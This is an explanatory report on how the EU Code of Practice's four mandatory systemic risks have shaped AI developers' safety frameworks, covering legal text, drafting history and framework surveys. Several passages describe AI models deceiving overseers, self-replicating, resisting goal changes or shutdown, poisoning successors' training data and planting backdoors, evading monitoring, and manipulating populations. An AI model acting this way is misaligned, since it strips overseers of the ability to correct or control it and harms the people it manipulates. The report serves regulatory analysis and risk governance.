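# How the EU Code of Practice's list of systemic risks has affected AI developers' safety frameworks

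## The AI Act, the Code of Practice and developers' safety frameworks

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large, versatile AI models. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. One of its three chapters, on safety and security, concerns only the most capable models and names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyber-attacks, and harmful manipulation of populations or decision-makers.

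Most leading developers already had a safety framework when the Code appeared. A safety framework is a company's own document setting out which severe risks it assesses, what thresholds it uses, and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Each company had chosen its own list of risks, and the Code introduced a common minimum list for all of them.

### Which models the rules cover

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*) and kept them separate from the rules for other AI systems. The general-purpose rules bind any "provider", meaning a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is headquartered, so they can affect the internal policies of companies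 in California and Washington state.

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Under its guidelines, the European Commission usually treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and can generate language, images or video.

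Few general-purpose models are classified as models "with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. Under the classification rule in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", even if nobody has identified a particular danger in it. The Act presumes these capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters passes the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission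 can also designate a model below the threshold, and can change the threshold as technology develops.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can contest the presumption in the same notification by arguing that the model does not match the most advanced models. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop applying; otherwise, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Releasing the model under an open-source licence does not remove these duties.

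The extra duties are in Article 55. The text, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires a provider to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources;
- track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay;
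- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 of the AI Act doesn't specify which systemic risks providers must assess. A provider relying on that article alone would have to decide for itself, and could justify a short list or a long one. The Code's safety chapter lists specific risks to assess.

### What kind of document the Code is

The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models, appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code. According to the Commission, the process began in July 2024 and involved more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The Commission and the AI Board, an advisory body of member states, endorsed the Code on 1 August 2025 as an adequate way for companies to show compliance.

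That endorsement did not make the Code binding. The Commission maintains that the Code creates no new obligations and extends no existing ones. *EU AI Act* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the Code as imposing extensive obligations, some of which may conflict with the way companies already divide up responsibility. The two descriptions can be reconciled because the legal duty is vague and only a few lines long, while the Code's safety chapter is long and detailed. A company that signs is accepting one particular reading of what the law already requires.

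Signing the Code gives only limited protection. Latham & Watkins point out that the AI Office can still fine a signatory, though it will take the company's commitments into account when it sets the amount. A provider may rely on the Code only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that carries a legal presumption of conformity. The European Commission confirms that a company may withdraw its signature at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated version.

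### What signing changes

Every provider of a model with systemic risk must meet the duties in Article 55 and faces the same maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the Code affects how a provider demonstrates that it has met those duties.

Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code. They can cite their adherence to it as evidence of compliance with the AI Act, and the Commission has said it will focus on monitoring that adherence.

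xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the safety chapter. On systemic risk it therefore stands exactly where Microsoft and Amazon stand. On transparency and copyright it has to show compliance by what the Act calls "alternative adequate means".

Meta did not sign any part of the Code, so it has to show by other means that it meets all the relevant obligations under the Act. It must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. Such a company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models for evaluation, because the AI Office knows less about how it complies.

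The gap analysis applies the Code's list to a company that refused to sign the Code. If Meta's framework left out one of the four risks, a gap analysis would presumably have to account for the omission. Latham & Watkins wrote in 2025 that the AI Office might, for practical reasons, look for comparable standards from non-signatories, although holding them to the Code itself would undermine its voluntary nature. The Commission's language has moved in the same direction. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that when the Commission announced the start of enforcement in July 2026, it listed four risks that makers of the most advanced models have to address: manipulation, cybersecurity, people losing control of AI, and damage to fundamental rights. Three of the four come close to items on the Code's list, and the Commission did not distinguish between signatories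 and non-signatories.

### Who has signed

Kroet reported 26 initial signatories in August 2025 in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. In September 2026, the European Commission's signatory page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 21 companies. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, France's Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The page listed xAI separately, for the safety chapter only. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were absent.

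The safety chapter is relevant only to the few of these companies that build models with systemic risk. No large developer appears to have changed its position by December 2026. In mid-October, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) still described Meta as having declined to sign.

In the summer of 2026, Meta signed a European code of practice on labelling AI-generated content (De Biase, 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*). That code is separate from the one that lists systemic risks and does not address them.

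### The timetable

The dates that matter for judging the Code's effect are these:

- **10 July 2025:** the Commission publishes the Code.
- **2 August 2025:** the AI Act's duties begin to apply to providers of general-purpose models.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission gains the power to enforce those duties, including with fines.
- **2 August 2027:** models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply.

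The last date is little help to developers that replace their leading model every few months, because each new model must comply from its release.

An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 caused some confusion about this schedule (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in the administration of justice, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models still began on time, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

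The Commission promised signatories leniency in the first year. If a company had signed but not yet implemented every commitment, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and work with it towards full compliance. It is unclear how strong this promise is, because the Commission worded it in two ways. In one set of answers, the Commission said the AI Office "will not consider" such companies to have broken their commitments and will not reproach them for violating the Act. In another, it said the AI Office "will not necessarily consider" them to have broken their commitments.

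In practice, the AI Office seems to have followed the friendlier version. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, calls the Office's approach before August 2026 very cooperative. The Commission could not fine providers between August 2025 and August 2026, whether or not they had signed the Code. So any developer that widened its framework in that year faced no immediate threat of a penalty, though it could foresee one.

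### Where safety frameworks came from

Developers began publishing safety frameworks almost two years before the Code came out. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

The practice spread through an international agreement. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to explain how the company would keep its models below them. The companies also promised not to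 develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below the thresholds.

The Seoul commitments were voluntary, like the Code, and no regulator enforced them. They also let companies choose which risks to cover, so a developer could meet them with a framework that covered two areas of harm or six.

One entry in Anthropic's policy shows what a framework contains. In spring 2025, the policy included CBRN weapons as one of its risk domains, the areas of harm that a framework covers. A model reached the threshold if it could significantly help a person with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The policy then required tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which a thief could copy) and stricter controls on what users could get out of it. In May 2025 Anthropic applied these safeguards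 to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

Adding a risk domain to a framework can require a company to decide what would count as dangerous, build tests that can detect it, and commit to a response that may delay or restrict a product. It can also change very little, if the company adds only a heading and a paragraph with no measurable threshold.

### The question

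Comparing the safety frameworks of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI from before and after the Code can help show whether its list of four risks led developers to cover more risks. Each company had published a framework, or a draft of one, by the Paris summit, five months before the Code came out. Three of the four accepted the Code's safety chapter, so they can also be compared with the one that did not.

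The comparison is weaker than it seems because the companies chose whether to sign. A developer that already assessed most of the four risks, or was planning to, gave up little by signing, while one that disliked the list had a reason to refuse. A difference between Microsoft and Meta in 2026 may only reflect one that existed in 2024. The comparison could also understate the Code's effect. Meta still answers to the AI Office under Article 55, and if that pressure led it to cover the same risks as the signatories, the Code would seem to have had no effect even though it had influenced all of them.

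Other factors also influenced developers' frameworks in the same months. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework whether or not they signed the Code. Models also became much more capable, which gave developers their own reasons to consider risks they had previously set aside.

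## What the Code's text requires a framework to cover

The Code's safety chapter imposes the same series of duties for each of its four listed risks. These duties matter more than the list because they determine whether a signatory can meet its commitment with a paragraph of text or has to build tests and set a threshold.

The European Commission publishes the chapter on its page for the Code, separately from the chapters on transparency and copyright. The 40-page chapter has ten commitments, divided into numbered "measures", and four appendices. Appendix 1.4 lists the four risks.

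### The four specified risks

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls the four items "specified systemic risks" and defines each in a few sentences. Under the chapter's glossary, whatever follows "including" in these definitions is a minimum, so a signatory can't leave it out.

The CBRN entry covers both attacks and accidents that a model makes possible. This includes cases where a model makes it significantly easier for malicious actors to design, acquire, release or use such weapons or materials, or significantly increases the harm they could do. The two effects need different tests. Anthropic's spring 2025 threshold, which concerned people with an undergraduate science degree, was about making weapons easier to obtain. A threshold for help to professional virologists would be more about the scale of the harm.

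Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. The definition again covers both lowering the barriers to attacks and increasing their impact. Its examples are finding vulnerabilities automatically, writing code that exploits them, using that code in real operations, and scaling up attacks. A model that only helps someone write a convincing phishing email would probably not meet this definition.

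Loss of control is the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition lists eight possible origins, including misalignment with human intentions or values, deception, self-replication, a model's resistance to having its goals changed, and a model creating or improving AI systems on its own. The drafters wrote that the risk "may emerge from" these origins instead of using the word "includes", so a signatory does not seem strictly bound to test for all eight.

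Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition might cover a chatbot that tries to influence a central banker before an interest-rate decision, but it does not cover one that talks a single customer into a bad purchase. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

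### An open search and a fixed list

Measure 2.1 requires a signatory to choose which risks to assess for a given model through an open-ended search for risks the model might pose, and to include the four specified risks regardless of what the search finds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares the Code with companies' frameworks, describes the measure the same way.

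The open search starts from five types of risk in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The company compiles a list of candidate risks from research, incident records, experience with similar models and relevant information from the AI Office. The Code also gives examples that signatories have to draw on, ranging from major accidents and environmental damage to discrimination, loss of privacy, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material.

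The company then examines the nature and sources of each candidate risk. A risk counts as systemic only if it meets the Act's definition, which requires, among other things, that it be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Features such as speed and irreversibility strengthen the case for counting a risk as systemic but aren't essential. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk, including what a model can do, what it tends to do, and the setting in which people use it.

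Suppose employers might use a company's model to screen job applicants, and the model might favour some ethnic groups. The company has to consider this risk because discrimination is among the examples. But much weaker models can discriminate too, so the company might conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. It could then stop there and would have followed the process correctly. It would still have to describe its search in the model report, the document on each model that goes to the AI Office.

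A company can't rule out the four specified risks in this way. Even if its model writes weak propaganda, the company must assess manipulation, though it may well conclude that the risk is acceptable. It can reuse earlier assessments that remain appropriate. The Code also lightens some duties for "similarly safe or safer" models, without removing any risk from the list. Such a model is roughly one that scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than an already assessed model and raises no materially different risk scenarios.

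The fixed list is therefore more useful than the open search for judging the Code's effect. Two signatories could run the open search honestly and identify different risks, so it proves little if a framework leaves out a risk that only this search would identify. If a framework leaves out one of the four specified risks, the omission needs explaining.

### From a listed risk to a measurable tier

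The work that follows is easiest to see with a risk the company has never assessed before. Take manipulation.

Under Measure 2.2, the company first develops scenarios in which the risk could occur. For example, a campaign group might use the model to hold long, personalised conversations with hundreds of thousands of undecided voters. The company decides how many scenarios and how much detail are appropriate.

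Next, Measure 3.2 requires the company to evaluate the model with methods that are at least state-of-the-art. Examples from Samwald and colleagues include simulations, adversarial testing and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something. For the election scenario, researchers might compare how much people's opinions change after talking to the model with how much they change after reading arguments written by a human. The company must also include open-ended testing to catch unexpected behaviour.

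Appendix 3 sets the standard for these tests. Results must be reproducible and informative about the world outside the laboratory. Testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it. They need relevant expertise and enough time, which the drafters suggest is at least 20 business days for most risks. The company must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe or an early search finds nobody qualified. Adding a risk domain under the Code could therefore take weeks of specialist work for a new model.

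The company then models the risk (Measure 3.3) by tracing how the model's abilities could lead to the harm. In the election example, it would have to consider how the group could reach voters, how long any change of opinion would last, and whether that change would affect how people vote. Finally, it estimates the probability and severity of the harm (Measure 3.4). The estimate may be a number or a label such as "moderate".

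Measure 4.1 is stricter. It requires the company to define measurable risk tiers for each specified risk and use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable and what safeguards it needs. The tiers must describe the model's capabilities, and may also take account of its tendencies or of risk estimates. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached. Otherwise, a company could keep a framework after its latest model had crossed every threshold in it, leaving none to serve as a warning.

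Under the Code, a company may use a criterion other than tiers only for risks outside the list of four. If the open search turned up a serious environmental risk and tiers did not suit it, the company could instead use a criterion such as a limit on energy use. For CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and manipulation, the company must use tiers, so a promise to monitor manipulation and respond as needed would not satisfy Measure 4.1.

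Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025) gave two examples of possible tiers in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, stressing that they illustrated only the structure. A model would reach the cyber offence tier if it could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. It would reach the loss of control tier if it sabotaged the development of later models by poisoning their training data and planting backdoors. The final text calls for tiers defined by capabilities, so a company using the sabotage example today would probably have to rewrite it as something the model can do.

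The company compares its findings with the tiers, adds a safety margin for errors and for later improvements in the model, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, Measure 4.2 requires the company to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve its safeguards and assess the risk again before going ahead.

### What goes into the framework

The Code indirectly requires a framework to cover the four risks. Under Measure 1.1, which lists the contents of a framework, a company must describe and justify its criteria for accepting risk, including the tiers under Measure 4.1. Those tiers must cover all four risks, although Measure 1.1 doesn't itself require the company to name the risks.

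For each tier, the framework must also describe in general terms the safeguards the company would need once a model reached it. For each risk with tiers, it must estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, with reasons. The remaining contents are more procedural:

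- the points during development at which the company runs quick additional tests;
- whether governments or other outsiders have a say in decisions to proceed, and how;
- who in the company is responsible for managing the risks;
- how the company updates the framework.

The company has to approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before placing that model on the market.

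Measure 1.3 requires every update to the framework to have a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the company changed it. The company must also reassess the framework at least every 12 months, counting from the model's release, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. In the review, the company must consider the models it expects to develop or sell over the next 12 months and any times it failed to follow its own rules.

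The changelog could be valuable evidence of the Code's influence. If a company added manipulation to its framework and gave the Code as the reason in its changelog, that would be much stronger evidence than the timing of the change. A vague entry such as "expanded risk coverage" would not show whether the Code prompted the change.

Under Measure 1.4, the AI Office gets the unredacted framework, and every later update, within five business days of the company approving it. The office can therefore check directly whether the framework covers all four risks, which outsiders often can't do.

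### What the company has to publish

The Code requires signatories to publish much less than they must disclose to the regulator. Under Measure 10.2, they publish a summarised version of their framework "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove material if publishing it would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A signatory whose models all count as similarly safe or safer does not have to publish its framework at all.

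According to the third draft of the Code, the second draft had required companies to publish redacted versions of their frameworks and model reports, which was already common practice in the industry. The drafters then limited this duty to cases where publication was necessary to assess or mitigate risk, saying that this fitted the AI Act better. The final text kept that condition and required only a summary.

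A risk missing from a public framework may therefore appear in the version that the AI Office holds. How likely this is depends on what is missing. A company could have good reason to hide the exact score at which a model becomes dangerous in biology, but saying that it assesses manipulation would probably not weaken a safeguard or expose a trade secret. A summary might still omit manipulation for brevity, though this would be odd because it is one of only four mandatory risks.

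Public frameworks are therefore better evidence that a company covers a risk than that it doesn't. Companies also have reasons outside the Code to publish, such as their commitments at the Seoul AI summit and California's SB 53, so a public document may describe what those require and leave out material meant for EU regulators.

### A framework with three risk domains

A hypothetical company has a framework that covers CBRN, cyber offence and automated AI research. For each domain, the company has defined a measurable tier that its models have not reached and described its safeguards. It signs the Code and starts comparing its framework with the text.

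CBRN and cyber offence need the least work. The company should check that its CBRN tiers cover radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological and chemical ones, and that they account for accidents. It must add estimates of when its models will exceed the tiers they have already reached. It has nothing on manipulation, so it needs scenarios, evaluations, an estimate and tiers for that risk. It can't substitute a general policy against election interference.

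Loss of control is the difficult case because the company already covers part of it. A model that could do AI research without people might improve itself, or build a successor, faster than its developers could check the results. The Code's definition of loss of control mentions models that autonomously create or improve AI systems, and its Appendix 1.3 lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

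A model's research ability doesn't determine whether people can control it. A model that is mediocre at research might still deceive the people overseeing it, copy itself to another computer or resist attempts to retrain it, and one that is excellent at research might stop whenever people tell it to. Research ability makes some losses of control more likely or more serious, but a company can't learn from a test of that ability whether its staff could still correct or shut down the model.

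The company could make a narrower legal argument that its existing tier for automated research already counts as a tier for loss of control. It would argue that Measure 4.1 calls for tiers defined by capabilities, that automated research is a capability, and that the definition of loss of control does not require coverage of every possible origin.

This argument is somewhat persuasive as a reading of one clause, but it fits badly with the rest of Measure 4.1, which requires the company to justify how its tiers ensure that the whole risk is acceptable. The company would struggle to do that if a model well below the research tier might evade oversight. Keeping the research tier and adding others, such as one for the ability to detect and undermine monitoring, would be safer.

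The revised framework would then cover all four specified risks. It would also have to describe the company's open search for further risks, and a changelog would have to explain the additions. Someone comparing the old and new public versions would see manipulation as a new domain. Loss of control might be less visible, because the company could put the new tiers under its existing automated research heading. Someone who only counted headings could therefore miss a real change in coverage, or mistake a renamed section for one.

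### How the list took shape

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, had a longer list of six risks that signatories would have to treat as systemic. These included large-scale illegal discrimination and automated AI research, which was listed separately from loss of control. Signatories could identify further risks, and the drafters asked readers which risks to add to the list and how it should deal with AI-generated sexual abuse material.

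| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as "loss of human oversight" | Listed | Listed |
| Manipulation | Listed with persuasion | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Listed separately | Within loss of human oversight | Within loss of control | Possible origin of loss of control |
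| Discrimination | Listed | Listed | For possible consideration | Example for the open search |

*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) reduced the six systemic risks to five by moving automated research into "loss of human oversight". It also drew a sharper line between two groups of risks. Signatories would "treat" the five as systemic risks, always including them when identifying a model's risks. They would only "consider" others, such as major accidents, privacy infringements, surveillance and non-consensual intimate images. Discrimination was still one of the five.

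This draft also explained how the drafters had chosen the risks. They looked at the legal definition of systemic risk and at features such as speed and irreversibility. They then considered whether major international frameworks recognised each risk, whether a model's developer could meaningfully assess it, and whether existing work had shown that at least some aspects of it could be assessed.

In a note in the Code's second draft, the AI Office said that systemic risk had to mean the same thing for all providers, whether or not they signed the Code, and that the list might therefore belong in the Office's own guidelines. Guidelines would have given the Office's reading of the law for every provider, which would have mattered a great deal for non-signatories such as Meta. The final list stayed in the Code, so only signatories have committed to it.

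The third draft, published in March 2025, removed discrimination from the mandatory list, leaving the present four risks. It also restored the name "loss of control" after readers found it clearer. The second draft had required a tier of unacceptable risk for every risk a company identified. The third required tiers only for risks on the mandatory list, because commenters had said tiers might not suit other risks. The final text makes tiers the default for every identified risk, with the exception described above for risks not on the list.

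The drafters missed the AI Act's 2 May 2025 deadline for the Code (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). When the final text came out in July, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter said in a statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that the work had involved difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the duties. They also called for regular reviews, so the list of four systemic risks may change.

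### The dispute over fundamental rights

The removal of discrimination from the list provoked the strongest public opposition. On 25 March 2025, politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they complained that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", which they said was never the intention of the final negotiations. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’*, reports that they also objected on broader legal grounds, arguing that the Code should not create a hierarchy of systemic risks because the Act contains none.

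Fortune (2025) reported that leading American AI companies had increased their lobbying against parts of the Act, and that the lawmakers feared the Commission wanted to please the Trump administration. In DutchNews' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025), the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak objected to a "complex maze" of criteria that narrowed what companies had to assess.

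Civil society groups made a similar case in *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter on the website of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy organisation. They were particularly worried about child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, which the draft had left in an appendix of voluntary considerations.

The drafters had explained in the third draft that they narrowed the list to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. They called some of the risks they left out serious, but thought other laws could deal with them better, naming the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

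The legal definition gives this reply some support, since biased decisions don't require an advanced model. The best counter-argument comes from the Act's preamble. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that Recital 110 acknowledges international approaches that identify harmful bias, discrimination and harms to privacy as risks. It would be strange for lawmakers to cite these risks when explaining the rules on general-purpose models if they meant the rules to exclude them.

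The drafters' appeal to other laws has also become less convincing since 2025. The amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, so one of the protections they relied on will take effect later than they expected.

Discrimination did not return to the mandatory list in the final text, but the drafters gave fundamental rights more weight than before. The third draft had offered its additional risks "for potential consideration", whereas the final version requires signatories to draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1 when compiling their initial list. The drafters also added to the sources of risk capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, according to IAPP's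 *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

The compromise is weaker than adding discrimination to the list of four systemic risks, because a company must consider discrimination but can decide that it isn't systemic. A framework that omits discrimination is therefore not evidence that a signatory ignored the Code.

### Whether anyone can measure manipulation

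A different complaint about manipulation is that the term is too vague for a measurable threshold. The drafting history partly supports this, because the definition changed in every version. The first draft included loss of trust in the media and the oversimplification of knowledge. The second draft focused on large-scale manipulation that threatened fundamental rights or democratic values. The third draft defined the risk by whether a model could cause people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, with significant harm on a large scale.

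That last test would have been very demanding, because an evaluator would need to know what people would have decided without the model and connect the difference to widespread harm. The final definition replaced it with "strategic distortion", but the glossary defines neither that phrase nor manipulation. Ordinary political campaigning also uses persuasion and personalised targeting, so a company has to decide for itself what counts as distortion.

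The drafters don't address this complaint in their notes on changes to the list. The practical considerations they applied in the second draft are the closest thing to a reply. To list manipulation under them, the drafters must have believed that methods for assessing it existed or could reasonably be developed. They removed these considerations from the third draft, explaining that the considerations might change and might depend on each signatory's circumstances.

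The final rules make the task more manageable by letting companies express their overall estimate of the risk in words and base their tiers on a capability. A company could then set a tier without having to predict the outcome of an election. For example, it could measure how far a conversation with its model shifts people's opinions, compare that with the effect of a conversation with a skilled human persuader, and set the tier at some multiple of the human result.

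This answers the objection that no measurable tier is possible, but not whether such a tier would measure the right thing. A paid volunteer who changes their mind during a half-hour study may change it back by the next week, and a real campaign would face rival messages and voters who never open the chat window. A signatory that leaves manipulation out of its tiers can cite a real scientific difficulty, but it accepted the requirement when it signed.

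### What developers knew in February 2025

The companies had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their frameworks. By then, the first draft of the Code had been public for almost three months, and comments on the second had closed on 15 January. Both drafts named manipulation and some form of loss of control. The chairs had also held workshops for model developers and received 354 responses to a survey on the first draft.

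Some developers may have added a risk to their February 2025 frameworks because they expected the Code's final text to require it. If so, a comparison that starts with those frameworks would miss part of the Code's influence.

Omissions from February are more informative, because a company that left out manipulation that month could already have seen it on two draft lists. If the company added manipulation after signing the Code, it is less likely that awareness of the European list alone explains the change, and more likely that the commitment does.

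The companies also influenced the Code. The drafters said they had drawn on industry best practice and developers' experience, and they favoured risks that someone had already shown how to assess. Where a framework and the Code both cover CBRN or cyber offence, the drafters may have adopted what companies were already doing.

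## Surveys of developers' frameworks before and after the Code

Several organisations have compared many companies' safety frameworks, some before the Code came out and some after. Their counts suggest that coverage of the four specified risks barely widened between March and December 2025, and widened somewhat more by June 2026. The numbers are small and depend heavily on which documents each organisation read and how it classified them.

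### The position in early July 2025

The best starting point is the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, the research organisation that first proposed this kind of framework in 2023. The report quotes the main passages of the twelve frameworks then available and lists the "threat models" in each, which correspond roughly to risk domains, but it does not score the frameworks.

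Eleven of the twelve frameworks covered biological or chemical weapons, and ten covered some form of cyber offence. Only two, from xAI and the South Korean company Naver, explicitly named loss of control, though six others covered automated AI research or autonomy more broadly. Only OpenAI's and the chipmaker NVIDIA's listed manipulation. Nearly all the frameworks therefore covered CBRN and cyber offence at least partly before the Code existed, and the Code had the most room to make a difference on manipulation.

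OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and Anthropic revised its own in May, so METR's March list was out of date for both companies by early July. For these two, the table below relies on the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which covers the revised versions. A few details come from two later surveys: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI risks by more than 100 experts, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices.

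| Developer | Framework | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Yes | Partly: advanced autonomy, including AI research | No |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Yes | Yes | Partly: automated AI research | No |
| xAI | Draft Risk Management Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
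| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Partly: chemical and biological | Yes | No | No |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes: deceptive alignment, plus AI research | No |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | Partly: chemical and biological | Yes | Partly: AI self-improvement | No |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Yes | Partly: under assessment | Partly: automated AI research | No |

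"Deceptive alignment" in Google DeepMind's row means that a model appears to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. For OpenAI, the table counts only the "tracked" categories, because OpenAI sets capability thresholds for them. Its framework also named nuclear and radiological risks and "long-range autonomy", but only as research categories.

None of the seven frameworks listed manipulation. OpenAI's earlier framework had included persuasion, but the April 2025 version dropped it, even though the third draft of the Code, published the month before, had manipulation on its mandatory list.

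### Whether any company covered all four risks

Two days after the Commission published the Code, Henry Papadatos wrote in the AI Frontiers commentary *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that no company's existing framework comprehensively addressed all four risks. According to him, Anthropic's policy lacked comprehensive risk management for cyber offence and didn't address manipulation, and Meta's framework omitted loss of control.

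Papadatos works at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' frameworks, and he had given feedback on the Code during its drafting, so he was not a neutral observer. But the table shows that none of the seven covered manipulation, so his claim holds for them even without the word "comprehensively". Both of his examples also match METR's findings.

The claim is less well supported for the months before. METR recorded in March that OpenAI's earlier framework covered cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and "model autonomy", which included a model replicating itself and doing AI research. On a generous reading, those headings cover all four risks, so the gap that Papadatos described in July had existed for only about three months and arose because OpenAI narrowed its framework.

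G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, may also have been an exception outside the seven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists four concerns for G42: biological threats, offensive cybersecurity, autonomous operation and advanced manipulation. METR lists only the first two in both of its editions. It quotes a passage from G42's framework that calls those two an "initial list" of capabilities to monitor, so METR probably counted the risks for which G42 had set thresholds, while the other survey counted risks mentioned elsewhere in the document. By either count, G42 would fall short of comprehensive coverage, because biological threats are only one part of CBRN.

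### How to count loss of control

The classification of autonomy makes a larger difference. Companies use several terms for risks near loss of control, and METR lists automated AI research, autonomous replication and deceptive alignment separately, with no shared heading. Any count therefore depends on which of these it includes.

If a framework counts only when it names loss of control or a model working against its developers, two of the seven frameworks in the table qualify, xAI's and Google DeepMind's. If autonomy in general is enough, Microsoft's also qualifies, bringing the total to three. If automated AI research is enough by itself, Amazon's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's qualify too, bringing the total to six. Meta's framework doesn't qualify under any of these rules.

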